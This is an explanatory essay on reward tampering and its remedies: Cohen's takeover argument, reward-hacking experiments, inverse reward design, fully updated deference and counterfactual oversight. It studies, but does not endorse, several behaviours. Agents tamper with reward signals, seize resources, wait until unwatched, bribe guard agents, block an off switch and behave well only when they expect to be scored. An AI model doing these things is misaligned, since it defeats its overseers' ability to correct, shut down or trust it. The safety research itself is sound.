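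Africa and Ting also tested the prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. In one version of the training the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. When Llama's grades set its reward on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92, compared with 0.55 when they had no effect on the reward, so roughly 0.37 of the inflation came from the link to reward. The models were trained with REINFORCE, which makes high grades more common simply because they are rewarded. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the models reasoned their way to that behaviour.

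### Agents that do not plan for reward

The main objection to the first two assumptions is that a trained agent may have no view about where its reward comes from, and may not be trying to get any reward, as Alex Turner argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to guess what earns points and check its guesses. It must learn what counts as success from some observation, and it could tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it a reward. A chatbot that had learned to seek the words "perfect, that's great" could interfere with what its microphone picks up. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes Cohen's further argument that if people can think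 of a possible source of the reward, a very advanced agent can too.

This answer is good for agents that must keep discovering what counts as success, but weaker for a network that developers train on a narrow task and then leave unchanged. Cohen accepts that such a network may do its task well without working out, as it goes, what it is meant to achieve.

In experiments, trained agents have also tampered with their reward signal where a good planner would not. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, received a signal for having their "needs" relieved, and they could top up that signal themselves. The total reward from the signal was capped, and solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. The agents still topped up the signal and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for topping up restored the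 intended behaviour.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid-world safety tests into text for language models. Training directly on the observed reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden measure of safe behaviour, because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early and never discovered safer ones. Agents that valued information as Cohen assumes would have explored more. Neither result shows what a far more capable planner would do, but both show that an agent can develop the predicted fault without reasoning as the argument predicts.

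Planning agents need not have the incentive either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse agents that judge every imagined future by the reward function they have now. A standard agent at step $k$ maximises the first of these sums, and the alternative maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

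Here $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed at that step. If the tidying robot rewrote the software to always record a 1, the first sum would go up, but the second would not, because today's reward function still gives 0 to toys on the floor.

In one example, a grid contains rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the reward function they installed mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also reach switches that change what the function rewards. A standard agent sets the switches to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that evaluates its plans with its current reward function leaves the switches alone, but if it foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The agent that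 behaves as intended plans as though its current reward function will always guide its actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

This protects the reward function but not the information going into it. A robot could still tape a picture of a tidy room over the lens, and its current reward function would give the picture a high reward. For that case, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the room. The picture would not change those beliefs, but the reward function would have to interpret them correctly.

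### A head start for the distal model

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a model that includes a planet, a computer and a simulated game whose result somebody could fake. The program would assume the simple model and never test it.

Designers might hope to give other agents the same kind of bias. Suppose, as before, that each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. In the worked example, the test stops being worthwhile when the agent's credence that the reward stands for the signal falls to 0.0005, which means that this hypothesis takes about 11 more bits to describe than its rival. If the agent had 10 million steps left instead of 10,000, the difference would have to be about 21 bits, so a thousandfold longer horizon requires only about ten more bits.

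Evidence can cancel an initial bias against the signal reading as quickly as a longer horizon does. Suppose the camera fails by accident and the log shows an undeserved 1. With a 5 per cent error rate, that single event multiplies the odds of the signal reading by 19, which is more than four bits of evidence. If the agent is trying to predict the number it receives, three such failures would cancel an 11-bit bias without the agent running any test of its own.

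Cohen also expects the gap in length to shrink as agents become more general. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so adding "the reward is what the camera sees" makes the model only slightly longer. The button trick widens the gap by making the proximal model longer. Cohen would like researchers to test whether enough tricks of this kind could stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all.

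### Tests that cost too much

Counting one step's reward as the test's only loss assumes that nobody objects to the test. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody notices the paper and switches the agent off, so that it loses the 8,000 it could have earned honestly. The expected loss is 80, against an expected gain of 20. The test is worthwhile only if the chance of being switched off is below about 1 in 400. Cohen replies that a brilliant agent can usually devise an experiment that sacrifices little reward. That seems plausible for a robot that spends hours alone with its camera, but less so for one that people watch closely.

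An agent can have a reason to avoid a test that would change its values. A person who expects one dose of a drug to change what she wants has a reason to refuse it, however cheap it is. Similarly, an agent that already values tidy rooms might foresee that controlling the signal would change its values, and so stay away from the camera.

An agent that no longer receives rewards can't run the test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that it may not need to, because an agent that never had a chance to tamper during training could later reason about how its rewards were delivered and reinterpret them as having come from that mechanism. Its behaviour could then change sharply when it got an opportunity to tamper. But without a test, the agent has only its prior to rely on. If it must choose between honest work worth 0.8 a step and tampering that is worth 1 under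 the signal reading and nothing otherwise, it needs a credence above 0.8 in that reading to prefer tampering. If it can do both at once, a much lower credence is enough.

### Keeping control of the camera

An agent that has settled on the proximal model still has to keep the camera showing a 1. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's summary for general readers in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the threats. The agent can always use more energy to reduce these risks. Raising the chance of permanent maximum reward from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$ is a tiny improvement, but the agent's objective gives it no reason to stop there. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would compete with people for all usable energy, and that if it won, people could not survive. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had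 already described the incentive to gain power to secure reward.

The obvious objection is that taking over the world is extremely hard, and that the large groups of people who have tried have failed. Whether it is possible also depends on what the agent can do, and a program that can only move chess pieces has very few options. Cohen's sixth assumption adds little to this question, since it applies only if winning is possible.

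Cohen also does not expect smaller attempts to serve as a warning. People would switch off an agent that visibly tampered without securing control, so an agent planning for the long term would wait until it could. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that testing is unlikely to uncover the danger in sufficiently capable long-term planners, and propose that developers should not be permitted to build them. The theory is also hard to check, because it predicts that an agent will behave well under supervision, which is also what one would see if the theory were false.

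Cohen also doubts that using other advanced agents to guard one would make it safe, because the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for the guards too if they raised no alarm. This objection assumes that the guards also act as if the reward stands for the signal, so it fails if the earlier steps of the argument fail for them.

### Cohen's view of five remedies

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways of avoiding the problem, and Cohen assesses each in the Hear This Idea interview. One is myopia, which means optimising rewards only over a period too short for the agent to benefit from taking over the world. *MONA* (2025) illustrates the idea with a grid world in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for every box it pushes into a hole, but the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can go on to collect the reward for all the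 boxes. Blocking the camera earns no reward in itself, so an agent that cared only about its next reward would have no reason to do it. Cohen worries that an agent limited to one hour might spend the hour breaking the clock. He would add physical isolation by sealing the agent and its human operator in a room and having the agent care only about rewards received before the door opens.

Cohen prefers imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and then does it. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did would have badly mispredicted human behaviour. He acknowledges that some safety researchers disagree, and that developers may not be satisfied with human-level performance.

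Quantilisation imitates a person but keeps only results in, say, the top tenth of what that person would achieve. It becomes dangerous when the selection is too strict for the accuracy of the imitation. If the imitator gives a one-in-a-million chance to actions that no person would take, a system that selects the best trillionth may choose only from those actions.

A risk-averse agent judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any model that fits its past reasonably well, and lets a human mentor act when every plan looks bad. Cohen expects it to eventually earn at least as much reward as the mentor. How far it could safely improve on the mentor depends on how pessimistic its designers make it.

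In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent works out a goal from what people do, without receiving rewards. Cohen thinks the ambiguity remains, because the recorded actions reliably put a record of human behaviour into the agent's computer, and the agent could take that to be their purpose. He allows that such an agent may find this reading less plausible from the start than a reinforcement learner would find the idea that reward stands for the signal.

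## Agents built to treat reward as evidence about what the evaluator wants

A standard reinforcement learner ranks possible futures by the reward it expects to receive in them. Daniel Dewey proposed a different design in *Learning What to Value* (2011). His "value learner" starts uncertain about its utility function, a rule that scores each possible future. Its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function, and the agent tries to bring about futures that score well under it.

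As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent considers every possible history $h$ of actions and observations, and picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of the history $h$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the credence the agent would have in the utility function $U$ after $h$. A reward is one of the observations in $h$, so it can change the agent's credences, but the agent does not add up rewards. If the tidying robot breaks the camera and the log shows a 1, the robot gains nothing unless it takes that 1 as a sign that the person likes what it did.

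In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) applied this idea to an ordinary reward signal. Their agent uses the rewards to infer the true utility function, so nobody has to write that function by hand.

### Asking and persuading

*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that a reward-maximising agent works against each attempt to stop it tampering with its reward signal, and that this problem goes away if the agent instead evaluates futures with a utility function. But if the agent has to learn that function from people, it may have an incentive to tamper with them. The paper gives the example of an agent that drugs people to make its job easier.

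Whether the tidying robot has such a motive depends on how it interprets evidence. Suppose it thinks the person is equally likely to want the toys in the box or sorted on the shelf. Boxing them is worth 10 if she wants them boxed. Shelving them takes longer, so it is worth only 6 if she wants them shelved. The wrong arrangement is worth 0. If the robot asks her first, it can expect 8.

Now suppose the robot could persuade her to answer "box" regardless of what she wanted. A robot that assumes her latest answer reflects what she values would expect 10 from boxing the toys, so it would persuade her. If the robot instead accounts for persuasion, it learns nothing from her answer, because she would have said "box" either way. It would then expect only 5 from boxing the toys, so it would prefer to ask her without persuading her. A designer who leaves persuasion out of the robot's model of her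 answers therefore gives the robot a reason to persuade her.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to a designer who writes a reward function instead of scoring cases one by one. The agent treats the function as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind. The paper compares this to conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

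A reward function here is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as toys boxed, minutes spent or vases broken. Let $w$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the stated ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The robot first works out how an agent following $\tilde w$ would behave in $\tilde M$. It records the average amount of each feature as $\tilde\phi$, so $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is how good that behaviour is by the designer's true standards. The likelihood of her stating $\tilde w$ is then

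$$P(\tilde w \mid w,\tilde M)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

The number $\beta$ says how good she is at designing rewards, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function she could have stated. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w,\tilde M)\propto P(\tilde w \mid w,\tilde M)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the designer must choose between two formulas, one that makes the robot box a toy in the training room and one that makes it do nothing there. The robot assigns equal probability to her valuing a boxed toy at 1 and at −1. With $\beta$ at 1, she has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the boxing formula if she values a boxed toy at 1, and a 27 per cent chance if she values it at −1. When she chooses it, the robot's credence that she wants toys boxed rises from 50 to 73 per cent. With $\beta$ at 3, it would rise to 95 per cent.

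If the training room has no vases, both formulas lead to zero broken vases there. Her choice is then equally likely under every possible vase weight, so the robot's credences about vases stay at their prior values. This holds even if she wrote a 0 next to "vases broken", because any other number would have produced the same behaviour in that room.

Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One uses a random sample of those functions. The other treats the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers her goal from those demonstrations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the method takes as known: the stated reward, the options the designer chose from, and how the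 agent plans.

### Going through the vase or round it

After training, the robot meets a vase in its path. If it goes straight ahead, it will knock the vase over, and a detour carries a penalty of 1. The true weight on a broken vase could be −3, 0 or +3, since the person might love the vase, not care about it or want to be rid of it. The robot considers these three values equally likely.

| Weight on a broken vase | Straight through | Detour |
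|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| +3 | +3 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |
| Worst case | −3 | −1 |

A robot that maximises expected reward goes through the vase, as it would if it took the designer's stated 0 literally. Inferring a distribution makes no difference here because the robot acts only on the distribution's mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a planner that picks the route with the highest worst-case reward, and it takes the detour.

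A better prior would also save the vase. If the robot gave the weights −3, 0 and +3 probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average weight would be −1.2, and the expected-value planner would go around the vase too. Such a prior could come from knowing why people value things. People often value one thing because it helps them get another, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a value learner needs to represent why they value an outcome. A robot that knew the person kept flowers in the vase, and liked having flowers, could work out that she would mind losing it.

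The designer's choice of zero point affects worst-case planning but not expected-value planning. If she measures every route relative to going straight through, that route scores 0 whatever the vase is worth, while the detour scores 2, −1 or −4. The detour's worst case is −4, so the robot drives through the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. Since the training rooms contain no broken vases, the robot then takes the detour.

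The robot can't check every possible reward function, so it draws a sample from the posterior. It can judge a whole route by the sampled function that is worst for that route, or choose the worst function separately at each step. The stepwise method was substantially more robust. Suppose a route passes five unfamiliar kinds of object, each with a one-in-three chance of being harmful under any given sampled function. With twenty samples, there is only an 8 per cent chance that at least one function makes all five harmful. The stepwise method only requires each kind to be harmful under at least one sampled function, and the chance of that is over 99 per cent.

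### Lava that nobody mentioned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, but the test map is 5 per cent lava, which the designer never thought to penalise. The researchers counted how often the robot touched the lava.

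In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for lava but no training data about that feature's weight in the reward. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may drive through the lava, whereas one that infers a posterior over possible rewards and plans for the worst case goes around it. In another version, the robot has two sensors that always agree during training. On the test map, one sensor reads some lava cells as target and the other reads them as grass. The literal robot may head for these cells, but the cautious one prefers a target on which both sensors agree.

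The harder versions have no lava feature. The robot sees 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. When the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the method worked about as well as in the simple versions. Every method did much worse when she first trained a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had the harder task of inferring which weights on the raw numbers matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and how uncertain those weights were.

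These results support the basic idea, but the researchers simulated the designer and chose their planning method after comparing several on versions of the same problem. They also acknowledge that a worst-case planner avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect asking the designer further questions to be important.

The designer can also give the robot more information by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each of these rewards as an observation of the same true reward, and reports that this makes the designer's job easier and improves the robot's performance. If one of the environments has a vase in the way, the robot can learn something about how she wants vases treated from the reward she wrote for it.

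### What the evaluator would say if she knew

Inverse reward design assumes the designer had a particular environment in mind. Michael Cohen's *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* describes an agent that is also uncertain about what its evaluator believes. The agent and the evaluator see the same actions and observations, but may interpret them differently because they started with different beliefs.

The agent assumes that the evaluator updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws one possible history of the world at random from those beliefs, and reports its utility as the reward:

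$$r_t=u(\hat s),\qquad \hat s\sim P_{\text{evaluator}}(s\mid \text{what both have seen})$$

The agent uses these rewards to learn $u$, but it chooses its policy to maximise the expected value of $u(s)$, the utility the evaluator would assign if she knew the true state $s$. The agent believes that people produce rewards by this procedure, but Cohen acknowledges that they don't.

In the discussion of the essay, Cohen gives an example with a good state worth 10 and a fake that looks identical but is worth −1. The evaluator mostly believes that the action leading to the fake does nothing, so she would mistake the fake for the good state and reward it. An agent maximising reward could exploit her mistake. Cohen's agent, which is nearly certain of her utility function, tries to reach the good state.

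Cohen conjectures, but does not prove, that this agent never tries to deceive its evaluator. The agent learns more about her utility function from rewards when she knows what state the world is in, so it has an incentive to keep her informed. The construction is far from practical because the agent considers every computable world, every computable prior the evaluator might have and every computable utility function.

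One commenter objected that the evaluator may now have a reason to deceive the agent, because it acts on its own beliefs about the world and she may think they are wrong. Suppose a cleaning spray leaves the floor either clean, which she values at 1, or damaged, which she values at −3. The agent thinks the chance of damage is 10 per cent, so it expects a value of 0.6 from spraying and sprays. She thinks the chance is 50 per cent and expects −1. If she pretends that damage is worth −10, the agent expects −0.1 and doesn't spray.

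Cohen accepted the objection and doubted that there is always a pair of strategies in which each side does what is best given the other's. But Cohen didn't consider this a serious problem, because a person would be wise to report her values honestly and not assume she knows something the AI doesn't. This is good advice when the robot knows more about floors than she does. But if she knows that this floor is unsealed wood and the robot doesn't, it could ruin the floor even though her rewards are honest. She would do better to tell the robot about the wood than to exaggerate her rewards, which would mislead it about her values in every later decision involving damage.

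### Planning with the current reward function

A less ambitious design keeps an ordinary reward function. The agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, as in the example of the rocks and diamonds. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

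This removes the incentive to change the reward function, but not the incentive to exploit its mistakes. The tidying robot may still break the camera, because today's software records a 1 when no judgement arrives. It may also push clothes under the sofa.

The guarantee also requires that the reward function depend only on the state of the world and be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that foresees changes to its reward function may resist corrections, as the one that kept collecting rocks did, but it will also protect the function from accidents.

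When people keep updating a reward function, it becomes a running estimate of what they want. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two ways to learn from these updates without giving the agent a reason to steer them. In one, direct learning, the agent pursues the intended reward function and treats each update as evidence about it. Under conditions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the updates is to make them more informative. This is mostly desirable, but the researchers note that an agent could get more information by forcefully interrogating people.

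In the counterfactual version, the agent pursues the reward function that people would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. If the tidying robot talks the person into accepting toys on the floor, it ignores the change, because she wouldn't have made it if the robot had stood by the door all day. But the robot may also ignore genuine corrections, such as a penalty for broken vases that she adds after it breaks one, because she wouldn't have added the penalty if the robot had stayed by the door.

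### When the model of the evaluator is wrong

Agents that infer what an evaluator wants need a likelihood, which is the probability that she would give a particular reward or correction if she wanted a particular thing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that a direct learner can't learn this likelihood from its data, because it never observes the true reward. The designer has to supply the likelihood. A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes at random but make serious ones less often.

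Real mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose the robot leaves a toy train on the rug every evening, and the person is so tired by then that she approves every photograph. The robot starts out undecided about whether she minds the train, and assumes that she makes a random mistake 5 per cent of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds that she doesn't mind by 19, so after three evenings the odds are 6,859 to one. The robot grows more confident with each further evening, even though she would approve the photographs whether or not she minded the train.

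Suppose the designer allows a 10 per cent chance that the person approves nearly all evening photographs, whatever they show. The odds that she doesn't mind the train can then never rise above ten to one, however many evening photographs she approves. This robot has a reason to ask her in the morning. But the designer chose the 10 per cent, and the robot can't tell from the evening scores whether it is right.

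Armstrong and Mindermann show how much depends on such assumptions. The probability of a person's behaviour $\pi$ given a reward function $R$ depends on her planner, the process that turns her values into actions:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

where the sum runs over possible planners $p$. Without a prior over planners, $P(\pi\mid R)$ has no definite value. They also prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Watching the person in more situations doesn't remove this ambiguity, because a planner can produce any pattern of behaviour.

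Knowing that people have biases is not enough to specify the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A model of the buyer would need to include the strength of the effect for each product. Asking people to judge their own rationality isn't enough either, because in another experiment some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

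This result rules out inferring values with no assumptions about how people decide, but it does not rule out inferring them with assumptions weaker than noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann point to a project that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a simple pattern of design errors and needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

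### Fully updated deference

Stuart Russell and others at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley have argued that an agent uncertain about what people want will let them switch it off, because it can take their reaching for the switch as evidence that it is doing something wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the agent may prefer to keep running, learn what they want and then act on it. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference, because an agent that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

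Suppose the tidying robot again assigns equal probability to the person wanting the toys in the box and wanting them on the shelf, but now either arrangement is worth 10 if she wants it. If she switches the robot off, she will do the job herself, which is worth 7. Watching her long enough to find out what she wants reduces the value of the outcome by 1.

| The robot's choice | She wants the box | She wants the shelf | Average |
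|---|---|---|---|
| Box the toys now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Let her switch it off | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Block the switch, watch her, then tidy | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With only the first two options, the robot lets her switch it off. With all three, it blocks the switch.

The danger is greatest when the person wants something the robot hasn't considered. If she wants the toys left out for a party, the robot still expects 9 from blocking the switch, and more observation will only help it choose between two wrong arrangements. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour people want.

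Defenders of Russell's approach reply that if the robot's hypotheses include the truth and its model of the person is right, blocking the switch does give her 9 instead of 7. They blame a bad prior, not the use of uncertainty. Critics answer that nobody knows how to write a prior that would lead to the right values even with unlimited evidence, and that an off switch is supposed to protect people when the prior is wrong. Uncertainty can still help while the robot has much to learn, but it can't replace that protection.

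The table also assumes that the person will tidy the room without help once the robot is off. If she could repair the robot and restart it, letting her switch it off might be worth 9.5, and the robot would allow it. But that value depends on the robot's estimate of how good the repair would be, which could be wrong for the same reason as its other estimates.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a design in which the agent accepts correction whether or not it is uncertain about what people want. The agent learns what people want, but plans as though nobody will change its learning process. It therefore has no reason to stop them from changing that process, and if its inferences start to go wrong, they can replace the process with a fixed reward function. The agent also has no reason to protect their ability to make this change, so they would have to make sure it didn't damage the controls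 by accident.

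## Cases the evaluator could have scored but did not

On an ordinary day, the person could score the robot's work but doesn't have time. Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, has argued that scoring a small random sample of rooms can be enough. Software picks the sample after the robot has acted, so the robot does best by treating every room as one the person might score. Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight.

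### A random sample, drawn afterwards

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano imagines an autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs a person's feedback, it flips a biased coin that lands heads perhaps once in 100,000 times. If the coin lands heads, the system consults the person, who can spend hours on a decision the system made in seconds. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

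Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies the idea to ordinary training. The agent acts, a random draw decides whether the evaluator scores the case, and the training procedure learns from the cases she scores. The agent must be unable to predict the draw, and training must continue for as long as the agent is in use. Under those conditions there can be no noticeable difference between scored and unscored cases, so an agent that behaves well in the scored cases must also behave well in the unscored ones. Christiano would be surprised if the draw ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator.

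Suppose the robot tidies 1,000 rooms and the person scores each with a probability of 5 per cent, or about 50 in all. Let $J_i$ be 1 if she would approve room $i$, and let $X_i$ be 1 if the draw selects it. Since the draw doesn't depend on what the robot did, the robot's expected total reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{1000} X_i J_i\Big] = 0.05\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{1000} J_i\Big]$$

The sum on the right counts every room she would approve, whether or not she sees it. If she would approve 95 per cent of careful jobs and 60 per cent of hurried ones, the expected reward is 0.0475 for a careful job and 0.03 for a hurried one.

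The factor of 0.05 does matter if effort reduces the robot's reward in every room. If careful tidying carries an extra effort penalty of 0.1 whether or not she looks, its expected reward falls below zero and the robot will hurry. The designer can prevent this by multiplying every score by 20, or by subtracting the effort penalty only in the scored rooms.

The sample also helps the designer estimate how well the robot is doing in the other rooms. If the person would approve 900 of the 1,000 rooms, a sample of 50 will usually contain between 41 and 49 approvals. This holds whether the robot has fixed habits or predicts her scores. Christiano describes the agent as trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly, but adds that this wording makes no technical difference to the system.

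### What a sample can miss

The robot can have a good average score and still do something terrible on rare occasions. If it does so in one of the 1,000 rooms, there is a 95 per cent chance that the person never scores that room. If a fault appears in ten rooms, there is still about a 60 per cent chance that she scores none of them. If the sample does include the room with the broken vase, she scores it only after the vase has broken.

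Continued training has the same limitation. If the household acquires vases and the robot knocks over every one it comes across, it will have broken an average of 20 by the time she first scores a room where it broke one.

The guarantee fails if the agent can tell in advance which cases the evaluator will score. Suppose a light on the camera comes on before the robot starts work in each selected room. The robot might then do work the evaluator would approve of in 95 per cent of the rooms where the light is on and only 20 per cent of the others. The approval rate in the sample would be 95 per cent, but the true rate across all rooms would be 24 per cent, and the training data would contain no evidence against this policy.

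A clue that only shifts the odds is less harmful. Whether the robot estimates a 2 per cent or an 8 per cent chance that a room will be scored, tidying it carefully still has a higher expected reward than rushing. But if the robot doesn't have time to tidy every room carefully, it will favour the rooms the evaluator is more likely to score. Designers of language models can't assume that their models will be unable to predict which cases will be scored, since some models reason about whether anyone is grading them.

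### Keeping the prediction away from the score

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) connects Christiano's proposal to Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle. An oracle is a system that only answers questions, and Armstrong's version predicts what people would find out if nobody read its answer. Dai restates the design as supervised learning, in which the system learns to match correct answers, with training that continues on randomly selected episodes. Dai also stresses that the system's output must not influence the answer it has to match. If the person saw a forecast that she would approve a room before scoring the room herself, she might go along with the forecast.

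Dai initially wrote that reward hacking could not happen if a secure program only measured the distance between the oracle's output and the independent answer. Alex Turner objected that the program is a physical system that the oracle might affect. Christiano replied that the training procedure would not favour such interference, but that a trained system might still attempt it for reasons of its own.

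Dai then accepted that a system that minimises its real error would behave identically to one that minimises the error the program reports in any training episode without hacking. Even a system that minimised its real error might change the correct answer to match its prediction. Dai concluded that designers would need a system that ignores its own influence on the answer, which seemed a rather unnatural thing for training to produce. Random sampling doesn't help, because both kinds of system do well in scored and unscored cases until one gets an opportunity to interfere.

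### Learning from the other 950 rooms

Training only on the scored rooms wastes what the robot observed in the rest. Christiano, Amodei and others discussed this problem in 2016 as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but the designers care about its reward across all of them.

The robot can learn from the scored rooms which features predict the person's score, then use those features to predict scores for the unscored rooms. It can also use evidence other than scores. In Christiano's example on Arbital, somebody who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can expect an objection to dropping them without ever having seen a box fall.

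If the scored rooms are chosen at random, the designer can use them to correct such predictions. Suppose a predictor trained on earlier rooms disagrees with the person in 2 per cent of the new ones. The designer averages its predictions over all 1,000 rooms, then adds the average of score minus prediction over the 50 scored rooms. If the true approval rate is 90 per cent, this estimate is typically off by about 2 percentage points, compared with 4 using the scores alone.

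In the active version of the problem, the agent chooses which episodes the evaluator scores. It can then learn faster by choosing the episodes where its predictions are least certain. But those episodes are not a random sample, so their average score is a poor estimate of the average for the rest. A designer who wants both faster learning and a reliable estimate can let the agent choose some episodes and select others at random.

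### Separating the task from the monitoring

When software fills in a 0 or a 1 for a missing judgement, it confuses how good the room is with whether anybody looked. A framework from 2024, the monitored Markov decision process, keeps these apart. (A Markov decision process is the standard model in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.) As Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, the agent interacts with an environment, where it does its task, and with a monitor, which determines whether it sees the environment's reward. For the tidying robot the split might look like this:

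| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | Where the toys are | Whether the camera is on |
| Action | Put a toy away | Ask for a score |
| Reward | The person's judgement of the room | −0.2 for asking |

Write $r^E$ for the environment's reward and $r^M$ for the monitor's. The agent should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\big(r^E_t + r^M_t\big)\Big]$$

although at some steps it receives only a symbol, $\bot$, in place of $r^E_t$. The environment's reward counts even when the agent can't see it. Parisi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, give an example with a button that turns monitoring on at a cost. The best policy there is to walk to the goal without touching the button, and so collect a reward that the agent never observes.

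Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared three ways of handling missing rewards. Their simulated robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and -1 for watering a wet one, but it sees these rewards only if it asks, which subtracts 0.2 from its total. One agent counted missing rewards as 0 and kept asking at every step, because watering a dry plant then seemed to be worth 0.8 with a request and 0 without one. A second agent discarded steps with missing rewards and learned to ask whenever it watered. The third trained a reward model on the rewards it saw and used the model's predictions at every step. It soon stopped asking and kept watering, which is the best policy.

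A monitored problem is solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that the agent could never tell apart from the true one. With a finite number of states, an agent can find such a policy by averaging the rewards it sees if three conditions hold. The agent can keep revisiting every combination of environment and monitor state, it has some chance of seeing each environment reward, and the monitor is truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or nothing. The broken camera, with its default score of 1, violates the last condition, and so do the hidden clothes if the true reward is for tidiness.

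### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Suppose the robot also tidies an attic that has no camera and that the person never visits. Agents often explore by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of actions they have rarely tried, and shrinking the bonus as they gain experience. The robot never receives a reward in the attic, so it will keep going back if its bonus shrinks only with observed rewards. Parisi and colleagues show that this kind of optimism can also make an agent settle on a poor policy before it has resolved its uncertainty. Their alternative converges to the best policy, but only if the agent can eventually observe every reward.

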